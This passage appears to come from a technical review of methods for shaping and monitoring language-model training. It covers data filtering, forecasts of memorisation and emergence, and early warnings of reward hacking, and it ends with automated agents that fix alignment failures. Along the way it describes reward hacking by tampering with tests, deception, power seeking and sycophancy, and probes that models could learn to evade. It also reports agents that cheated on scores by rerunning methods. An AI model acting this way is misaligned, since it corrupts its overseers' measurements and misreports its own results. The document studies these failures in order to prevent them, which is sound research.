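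However, the method makes its disturbed copies with the same kind of noisy sampling used for LLC estimates, and Ji and colleagues found that this sampling wrecked the billion-weight Pythia model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) adds that the method does not include repeated training runs from the checkpoint, so it can't show whether the network's response is reproducible.

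### Patterning

Wang and Murfet run this relation backwards to choose data that should produce a desired structure. If $dh$ is a small change in the mixture of training data, the internal quantities $\mu$ change by

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh$$

where $\chi$ is now a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each internal quantity and a column for each kind of data. To get a desired change $d\mu_{\text{target}}$, they use

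$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The symbol $\chi^{\dagger}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in data that produces the desired change in the quantities, or comes as close as possible. With one quantity and one kind of text, this means dividing the desired change by the effect of one extra unit of text. If an extra unit raises the quantity by 0.5, raising it by 1 takes two units. If the text has almost no effect, the result is a very large change in data. Reweighting cannot alter a quantity that none of the available data affect.

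They first tried to control the induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which has 3 million weights. They used the susceptibilities of the model's 16 heads to compute one number for each token. This number was strongly negative mainly where a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair. They then trained new models with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each setting.

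With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual, and models trained with 4 often had three, while ordinary models typically had one. Olsson and colleagues had already shifted this transition by changing the architecture, and this experiment shows that changing the data can shift it too.

It is less clear that the susceptibilities were necessary. Researchers already knew that induction heads exploit repeated sequences, and Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with simply ignoring the loss on repeated pairs. As a side effect, suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

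A second experiment tested which of two algorithms networks learned for judging strings of brackets. One accepts a string only if the brackets nest properly, as in "(()())". The other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings for which the two algorithms give different answers, such as "())(", so a network could score perfectly with either. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which algorithm it had learned.

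In theory, if two solutions have equal loss, training should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, identified two types of string, and added more of each type to a separate copy of the training data. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

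| Training data | Average accuracy on strings where the algorithms disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that nest except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| More strings with nearly equal counts, mostly in the wrong order | 0.497 |

Only the nesting algorithm gets these strings right. The strings with two extra closing brackets raised the nesting algorithm's LLC as intended, and all 100 networks learned to count instead. The other strings were supposed to raise the counting algorithm's LLC, but they lowered the LLC of both algorithms, and the nesting algorithm's fell more. The result therefore went in the predicted direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

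This is still impressive control, given that both algorithms classify every added string identically. But the method needed trained examples of both algorithms before it could favour one, which a developer trying to prevent an unknown mechanism would not have. Wang and Murfet also used a language model about 10,000 times smaller than the larger Olmo 3. Even at that size, they computed susceptibilities for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text, which they reused to save time and computation.

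### Removing a subject from the training data

The large data experiments use a much simpler approach that needs no attribution formula. Researchers remove text about a chosen subject, train a new model from scratch, and compare it with a model trained on the full data to see directly what the removal did.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens, to keep them from learning a set of biology facts. Experts had chosen these facts as harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. The strong filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used the same filter for that stage, but in the final 50 billion tokens a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as safe.

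Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the benchmark for this knowledge, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models performed at about chance level on that version, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

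The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about it, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while the safeguards had only suppressed it. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not very much training.

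If an article about farming contains one sentence about vaccines, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless test subject. In one version, they ignored the loss on medical tokens. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never saw them. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering worsened medical predictions as much as document filtering did, but worsened biology predictions less.

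They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. By their estimate, the largest model with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 estimate warrants some caution because it seems to rely on extrapolating to models smaller than any they trained. Training computation at these sizes is roughly proportional to the square of the number of weights, so their largest model used only about 900 times as much as their smallest.

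On two medical exams the filtered models scored around chance, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably fall.

### What else changes

Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at predicting biology text because biology borders on medicine, and more aggressive filters worsened predictions in other subjects too. Filtering also affected later training. When the team taught chat models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents began refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals.

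Rathi and Radford think this model mainly learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it would have trouble telling apart subjects missing from its training data. A simple classifier reading the filtered models' activations did struggle to separate neurology from infectious disease. Filtering would therefore make it harder for a developer to get a model to refuse questions about only one of these subjects.

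A model trained without certain knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of filtering and safeguards they tested withstood further training and supplied passages together.

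Filtering harmful or toxic text has had less reliable results. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on filtered data, then trained to behave safely, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They speculate that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, but that a tendency such as rudeness can emerge anyway because it needs no precise knowledge. This explanation fits the evidence so far.

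Removing text also changed how the filtered models trained on the rest, because they had to repeat some of it to reach 550 billion tokens. Standard tests showed no harm from this, though O'Brien and colleagues accept that the tests may miss some effects.

Adding data to reinforce the removal can also backfire. The team had a language model write inaccurate documents about the missing subject, expecting them to suppress the knowledge further. Training on these documents often raised benchmark scores instead, perhaps because they familiarised the model with biological concepts that helped it guess.

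### Language models as labellers

Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so language models already do much of the labelling. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 70B to extract keywords from 24,453 scientific documents. Its classifier was a much smaller language model, trained on labels from both experts and other language models. Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

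Rathi and Radford used automated interpretability to label medical tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote an explanation of each of the roughly 16,000 features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a fully trained model, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which explanations were medical. After discarding poorly scored explanations, they had 600 features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

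Running the SAE on all the training text would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier on these labels to do the filtering. This is a rare case in which automated explanations of one model's features helped determine what another model learned. The SAE's contribution was modest, though, because classifiers trained on Claude's labels for whole sentences or documents filtered almost as well.

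Researchers can also screen data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. But any filter can miss influential text that doesn't look relevant, and traits can pass from one model to another through generated data. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting data by its measured influence instead, which would require far more reliable attribution scores than current methods produce.

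Rathi and Radford also labelled their data using models much more capable than the ones they were training. The developer of a frontier model has no stronger model to use for labelling. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token classifiers improved on labels from a weaker model, while document classifiers did not, but the stronger classifier had only 224 million weights.

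## Predicting behaviour before it appears

A developer who filters a subject out of the training data has already guessed that it will cause trouble. Warning of problems the developer didn't guess would have to come from the training run itself, or from cheaper runs before it. Changes inside a network often come before changes in its behaviour, but nearly all the evidence for this is from finished runs.

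### The trouble with hindsight

Some signals that fit a finished training run cannot be computed during the run. For example, Nanda and colleagues' progress measures for grokking track five frequencies that the team identified in the fully trained network.

Hindsight also makes it easy to find a signal by luck. Suppose a researcher plots 200 internal quantities over a training run, and each curve bends sharply once, at a random moment unrelated to the ability of interest. About ten of the curves will bend in the 5% of the run just before the ability appears. Any of those ten could be mistaken for an early sign of the ability, even though it wouldn't help predict when the ability will appear in another run.

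To test whether a signal gives real warning, researchers have to fix the signal, the alarm threshold and the predicted event before seeing the outcome. They also have to count false alarms, which is impossible in a study that includes only runs where the event happened. Barez and colleagues conclude that early-warning signals still need this kind of test, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance.

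Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so researchers often test a forecasting method on old training runs and hide the outcomes from it. This is a fair substitute as long as the researchers didn't know the outcomes when they designed the method.

### Which passages will a model memorise?

A language model can repeat private details from its training text word for word. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer could use less compute than a full training run to predict which passages a model would memorise. They prompted Pythia models with 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. To make the forecast, they assumed that the finished 12-billion-weight model would memorise the same passages as a smaller model, or as an earlier checkpoint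 of its own.

In the table, precision is the share of passages forecast to be memorised that the final model did memorise. Recall is the share of passages the final model memorised that the forecast had included.

| Source of the forecast | Computation, compared with the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
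| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Suppose the final model will memorise 1,000 private passages. The smallest model's list would contain about 206 passages, nearly all of them correct, and omit 803. Recall matters most here because a false alarm costs the developer only a cheap trial model, while a miss costs a full training run and produces a model that leaks. By that standard the forecasts are poor, since recall passes 0.9 only after the developer has spent most of the money. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

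Biderman and colleagues still offer some advice on using limited computation for forecasting. When more than about a tenth of the final run's computation is available, it is better to finish training a small model than to stop a large one early, as the two 58% rows suggest. They also recommend putting the worrying passages early in the small model's data, so that the test covers them. The team made these forecasts after the final model already existed, but the method is so simple that hindsight could have improved it little.

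### Emergence laws

As long as a model's pretraining loss is too high for it to beat chance on a test, there is nothing to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this. If they fine-tuned weak models on the task, accuracy began to rise at a higher loss, and more fine-tuning examples moved that point further. They described accuracy at pretraining loss $L$, after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, as

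$$\text{accuracy} = B + A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\ 0\big), \qquad E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

$B$ is the starting level and $A$ is the slope of the improvement, which begins once the loss falls below $E(D)$. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Suppose $\alpha=1$, and that improvement begins at a loss of 2.05 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 1.93 with 100. Extending the same line in $\log D$ to the five examples that might fit in a prompt gives 1.77, the forecast loss at which a model without any fine-tuning begins to improve.

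The team fitted this "emergence law" to checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model that did little or no better than chance when prompted, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which improvement began. They also left out the small model's later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. Measured in computation, the lead was 4.3 times on a general-knowledge test and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on tests of grammar and common sense.

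These figures slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, because the team compared versions of it on the same four tests, whose answers it knew. The team also used the formula to make one forecast whose answer was unknown. Meta's Llama 2 models scored near zero on a set of difficult programming problems, and the formula implied that a version with about 325 billion weights would begin to solve them, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data. The forecast does show that an error of 0.1 nats can be large, since the 70-billion-weight model and the hypothetical 325-billion one differed by 0.15 nats.

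Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. They also warn that the law may fail for models with a different architecture or training method. This matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining, because pretraining loss can't reflect what a model learns later.

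Other forecasts start from the finished model. Barez and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries to up to a thousand times as many queries. This helps a developer predict what users will encounter, but it comes too late to predict what training will produce.

### Signs inside the network

If a circuit forms before the ability it supports, detecting it could in principle give earlier warning of the ability than any test of behaviour. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models learning facts about individuals went through a long plateau in which their recall did not improve. The researchers took attention patterns from one model at different points in training and gave them to another model learning the same task. Patterns from later in the plateau made the task easier to learn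 than earlier ones did, which supports the idea that the recall circuit was forming during the plateau.

However, the researchers knew where the plateau ended. A forecaster would need to measure how developed the patterns are at the end of the plateau in several runs, then use that value to predict when recall will improve in a new run. Each measurement also requires training a second model, which would take a lot of compute to repeat throughout a large run.

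Fine-tuning is a more practical place to try prediction, because it is short and developers do it often. A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes behaves badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Barez and colleagues cite Wang and others (2026), who used features for different "personas" in a model's activations to predict whether a fine-tuned model would become misaligned in this way. They also cite Zhang and others (2026), who predicted a model's alignment from signals available before fine-tuning began.

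These signals are much more useful when they are available before fine-tuning, because the developer can then reject the dataset without training on it. If the developer has to measure a feature in the fine-tuned model, the harm has already happened, but the feature can still serve as a quick test for behaviour that ordinary questions might miss.

### Warnings of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code.

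Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, studied a small training pipeline in which a learned model supplied the reward. He compared the same examples at successive checkpoints and classified a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while ratings from two outside language models fell. Under the most aggressive training, this happened in 14.45% of cases. In 3 of 12 settings, hacking was visible in individual examples but not in checkpoint averages.

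He then used measurements from before each change to predict whether it would be hacking. Barez and colleagues list the reward model's uncertainty, the model's drift from its starting point and the diversity of its answers among the diagnostics. The prediction had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen case that turned out to be hacking has an 82% chance of having a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

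The number of false alarms depends on how common the event is, although the AUC does not. Suppose the risk scores of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.82, a threshold that catches 80% of the real cases will also flag about 32% of the harmless ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 cases.

| How often hacking occurs | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | False alarms per case caught |
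|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.45% | 11,560 | 2,890 | 27,700 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 32,000 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 32,300 | 400 |

At the rate of real cases Abahana observed, a person could reasonably check every alarm. If only one example in a thousand were a real case, they would read about 400 harmless examples for each real one. A stricter threshold that flags only 1% of harmless examples would then raise about 65 false alarms for each real case caught and miss 85% of real cases. The score could still help people decide which examples to check first.

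Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights, rewarding it for passing tests that had three deliberate loopholes. By the end of training, its programs passed 86% of these tests but only 12% of a complete set. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a proposed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the tests might be exploited. Two other language models graded the replies.

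The grades for these three abilities rose in that order, before hacking became frequent. Among checkpoints that still hacked rarely, high grades predicted that hacking would later become common. Ablating the matching directions in the model's activations also reduced hacking, so the grades probably reflect something related to its cause.

When the team switched to rewarding correct solutions, hacking fell but the grades stayed high, and hacking quickly returned when the team brought back the flawed tests. A high grade therefore shows that the model has learned how to hack, while the reward affects whether it does. The method also relies on the model answering honestly. Measuring activations doesn't fully remove this reliance, because Beigi and colleagues found the activation directions using grades of the model's own answers.

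### Forecasting a run that hasn't started

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. They defined its onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers were hacks. How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict the onset, because some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach it.

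Their simulator ignores the network's weights and activations. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities $S_t$ that an answer at step $t$ will be correct, a hack, or something else. It draws a batch of imaginary answers $B_t$ from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1}\propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

The factors $\alpha$ strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a prompt starts at 50% correct, 10% hacks and 40% other. If the $\alpha$ factors are 1, 1.5 and 0.9 respectively and $\beta$ is zero, the products are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.36. After rescaling these to add up to 1, hacks rise to about 15%. The working version makes the update on a logarithmic scale. An answer to one prompt can also change the probabilities for others.

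The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict the median onset in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. Some of the difference between the two errors is expected, because both medians in the second comparison are subject to chance.

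The runs that start hacking early matter more for a warning than the median run does. The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would start hacking (0.079 against 0.083, where lower is better). It also needs earlier runs with the same prompts and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict the use of a loophole that nobody has noticed.

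Still, this is the most convincing forecast of a safety problem so far, because the team acted on it. They used the simulator to choose an order for the training prompts, and real runs in that order trained for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

### How much one run can tell

The 23.5% error also measures how much the onset varies by chance, since the real runs differed only in their random seeds. If the median onset of five runs is step 100, the median of the next five could easily be step 75 or 125. A forecast based on one run would usually be even less reliable.

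Pretraining looks steadier, but the loss spiked in two of the ten PolyPythias runs at the largest size. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have had an 80% chance of seeing no spike. Even ten normal runs are weak evidence against a rare failure. If 4% of runs go wrong, all ten will look normal about two-thirds of the time.

Few developers could afford to train a large model ten times. Ten runs of the larger Olmo 3 would cost $27.5 million. A cheaper option is to start several continuations from one checkpoint, each with different random choices, and check whether they reach the same region of weight space. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Frankle and colleagues (2020) in which continuations from early checkpoints could reach regions separated by higher loss. Continuations from later checkpoints tended to reach regions joined by a straight path of low loss.

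A forecast from a single run should therefore become more reliable once its continuations agree, though by then less of the run is left to change. The developer would also have to compare how the continuations behave, because two networks joined by a low-loss path can still work in different ways.

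## Changing training in response to internal measurements

A warning during a training run is most useful if the developer can still change the run. Barez and colleagues describe a loop for doing so, with four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints. It can be a test of behaviour or an internal measurement.
2. Fix the acceptable range in advance, and decide what to do if the quantity leaves it.
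3. If it does, intervene, for example by changing the data or the architecture, or by returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with different settings.
4. Test the model again, and keep checking that the problem doesn't come back as training continues.

Suppose a measure of flattery stayed between 0 and 1 in earlier runs, and the developer decides beforehand to return to an earlier checkpoint if it reaches 2. At step 40,000, the measure is 2.3. Without that rule, a developer in the middle of an expensive run could easily decide that 2.3 was fine. But if the run cost as much as the larger Olmo 3's, every false alarm that discarded a tenth of the training would waste $275,000.

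The fourth step has to cover more than the original problem. Barez and colleagues cite Borkar and others (2025), who found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains.

According to the survey, no published system runs the whole loop at scale, from measuring a network's internals to changing its training in response, though researchers have demonstrated individual steps. Companies may be doing more than they publish. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models, and OpenAI has not fully explained how it achieved this.

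### Persona vectors

The survey's best example of the loop comes from fine-tuning and uses persona vectors, the activation directions for character traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A program can find such a vector from a plain-language description of the trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups, one with the trait and one without:

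$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

The program keeps the vector from the layer where adding it changes the model's behaviour most. If the average activations are (4, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the vector is the difference, (3, 0), so only the first activation matters for the trait. If fine-tuning moves the model's average activations from (1, 1) to (2.5, 6), the model has moved halfway towards the trait, because the first activation has risen by 1.5 out of 3 and the large change in the second is irrelevant.

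Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning, intended or not, correlate strongly with movement along the relevant vector. Before fine-tuning, a developer can also project the training data onto the vector to flag datasets and individual examples that would induce the trait.

The third use sounds backwards: to keep the model from acquiring a trait, the developer adds the trait's vector to its activations during fine-tuning. Let $w$ be how far the weights have moved the model towards the trait, and $s$ the amount of the vector that the developer adds. If the data fit best when the total is 3, the loss might be

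$$L=(w+s-3)^2$$

With $s=0$, training moves $w$ to 3. With $s=3$, the loss is already at its minimum when $w=0$, so training leaves $w$ unchanged. When the developer stops adding the vector after fine-tuning, the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning. With $s=2$, training moves $w$ to 1, and with $s=4$ it moves $w$ to −1, leaving the model with less of the trait than it had at first.

A real network can express a trait in more than one direction, so this method limits the trait but does not guarantee its absence. The developer also has to name the trait beforehand. The method is relatively easy to apply in fine-tuning because feature directions stay roughly in place. Ge and colleagues saw most features turn by nearly 90 degrees over a pretraining run, so the developer would have to recompute the vector repeatedly during pretraining. Data that show no sign of the trait would be a harder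 test of the screening. The survey describes one such case, in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from lists of numbers.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Gradient routing controls where in the network a subject is learned. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method multiplies gradients by numbers that depend on the training example, usually 0 or 1. For a component with output $h$, the network uses

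$$\tilde h=m\,h+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but blocks the gradient. The prediction is therefore the same whatever $m$ is. If $m=0$, however, the example can't change the weights that produced $h$ through this path.

Suppose a developer divides every layer into a large block A and a small block B, and sets $m=0$ for block A whenever the text is about viruses. Block A still helps to predict that text, but only block B learns from it. After training, the developer can switch off block B for the public and leave it on for approved laboratories. Producing both versions by filtering the data would require two training runs.

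Barez and colleagues point out that routing makes a later step, such as switching off block B, cleaner, but doesn't make a model safer by itself. Routing also needs labels, and if the labelling misses a passage about viruses, block A will learn from it. The obvious test is to remove block B and compare the result with a model that was never trained on viruses, both on that subject and on everything else.

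The order of the data can have a similar effect without any masks. The survey cites Bruijns and others (2026), who pretrained a model on one task before another. The model learned the tasks in separable circuits, and later training to refuse one of the tasks was more precise.

### Choosing what to learn from each example

A single training example teaches a model many things at once. Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes letting developers choose which of these things the model learns. It argues that developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again, with no way to steer training during the run.

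Its example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. To see what the text would teach, Goodfire takes the features of a sparse autoencoder and calculates for each one

$$a_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here $z_{i,t}$ is how active feature $i$ is on token $t$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the pirate feature has an activity of 2 on a token and its direction has a dot product of −0.3 with the gradient, that token contributes −0.6 to the sum. The minus sign means strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Goodfire found features for mathematics and pirate speech on the list, but also features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

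A developer might want a model to learn arithmetic from data that also reward pirate speech, without learning to talk like a pirate. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. The company's principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent. It says other algorithms can select what the model learns, and names patterning, preventative steering, gradient routing and concept ablation fine-tuning as influences.

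In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer removes a concept's direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) from the activations while the model trains:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

With $u=(1,0)$, the activations (2, 5) become (0, 5). The model has to fit the data without that direction, and the developer stops removing it once fine-tuning is over. Unlike preventative steering, which supplies the concept during training, this method withholds it. That should work if the model can fit the data in some other way. If the data require the concept, as examples of pirate speech do, training will probably rebuild it in another direction, which is the failure Goodfire describes.

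Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written set of principles will eventually watch every update and decide what the network should learn from it. Current techniques are far from this. The essay says they shape fairly simple behaviours and small circuits, mostly after pretraining, and that the meaning of a network's components can change while the tools stay the same. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. It offers customers a platform for designing models this way and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, raised $150 million around the time it announced the programme.

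### Does the measurement survive being used?

The main objection to changing training in response to internal measurements concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training penalises high readings. The readings will fall if the model makes less up, but also if it makes up just as much and its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it. Both changes reduce the penalty, and a developer who sees only the lower reading can't tell which occurred. A developer who trains and tests without using internal measurements has at least not trained the model to produce low readings.

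Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail in this way, but *Features as Rewards*, which it published in February 2026, reports an experiment in which a modified version didn't. The company used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, which are claims a model makes up. The reward came from a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. Changes in the trained model's activations could therefore affect the reward only by changing what it wrote. Hallucinations fell, and the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations.

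This is good evidence that training on an internal signal does not necessarily make that signal unreliable, at least for hallucinations. Developers can check many factual claims against a source, so they would have a fair chance of noticing if the probe stopped working. They have no comparable check for hidden aims, which are what they would most like a probe to detect.

Another reply is to keep some measurements out of training. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training, because they have to run constantly, and saving slower ones, such as interpretability agents given plenty of time, for a final test. It concedes that many tools share assumptions about how networks represent things, so a change in the network that makes one tool inaccurate may do the same to others.

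The held-back test also loses value every time a developer acts on it. Suppose that of 100 possible training runs, 10 would produce a good model, 89 a bad one that fails the test, and 1 a bad one that passes. A developer who trains once has a 1% chance of ending up with a bad model that passed, but one who retrains until a model passes has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. The survey's loop has this problem whenever it goes back to an earlier checkpoint and tries again, so the fourth step should use a measurement that didn't trigger the third.

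A developer can also use the measurement only to choose training data, as in screening with persona vectors. If the readings come from the original model before training, the new model can't influence them. But the developer can't use the same screen to check the data that passed it. If the screen catches 900 of 1,000 harmful examples, running it again will find none of the remaining 100, so an empty second result doesn't show that the data is clean.

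### Agents that improve a model's behaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, automated much of the loop using tests of behaviour instead of internal measurements. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in finished open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

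Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

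If a model scores $b$ on a test before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method has closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages over three to five tests, so uneven progress lowers it. Closing 75%, 75% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an overall score of 38%, and a method that fails to improve on one of the tests scores zero.

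| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% |
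| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted when another language model tried to provoke the behaviour in conversation.

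Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The highest of that many scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

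Anthropic, which supported the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% averages the best methods from several runs and the 20% averages all the human proposals. Comparing the best methods from each group, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at 20%.

All ten reported methods also lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general ability did not catch these drops because it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion weights, the best accepted method closed 21.6% of the gap across ten kinds of harm. A rejected method closed 48%, but the model trained with it also refused more harmless requests.

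Internal measurements played a supporting role, and only the model's behaviour was used to judge whether a method had worked. About a quarter of the 1,601 methods used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations. For sycophancy, the agents used steering to produce less flattering answers and then trained the model on those answers.

The team also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, an arrangement that developers may eventually want. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains in any of their experiments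 would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none of the reported results came from cheating. The agents weren't trying hard to hide it, though, so this is little evidence about whether cheating would be found in an agent that tried harder.

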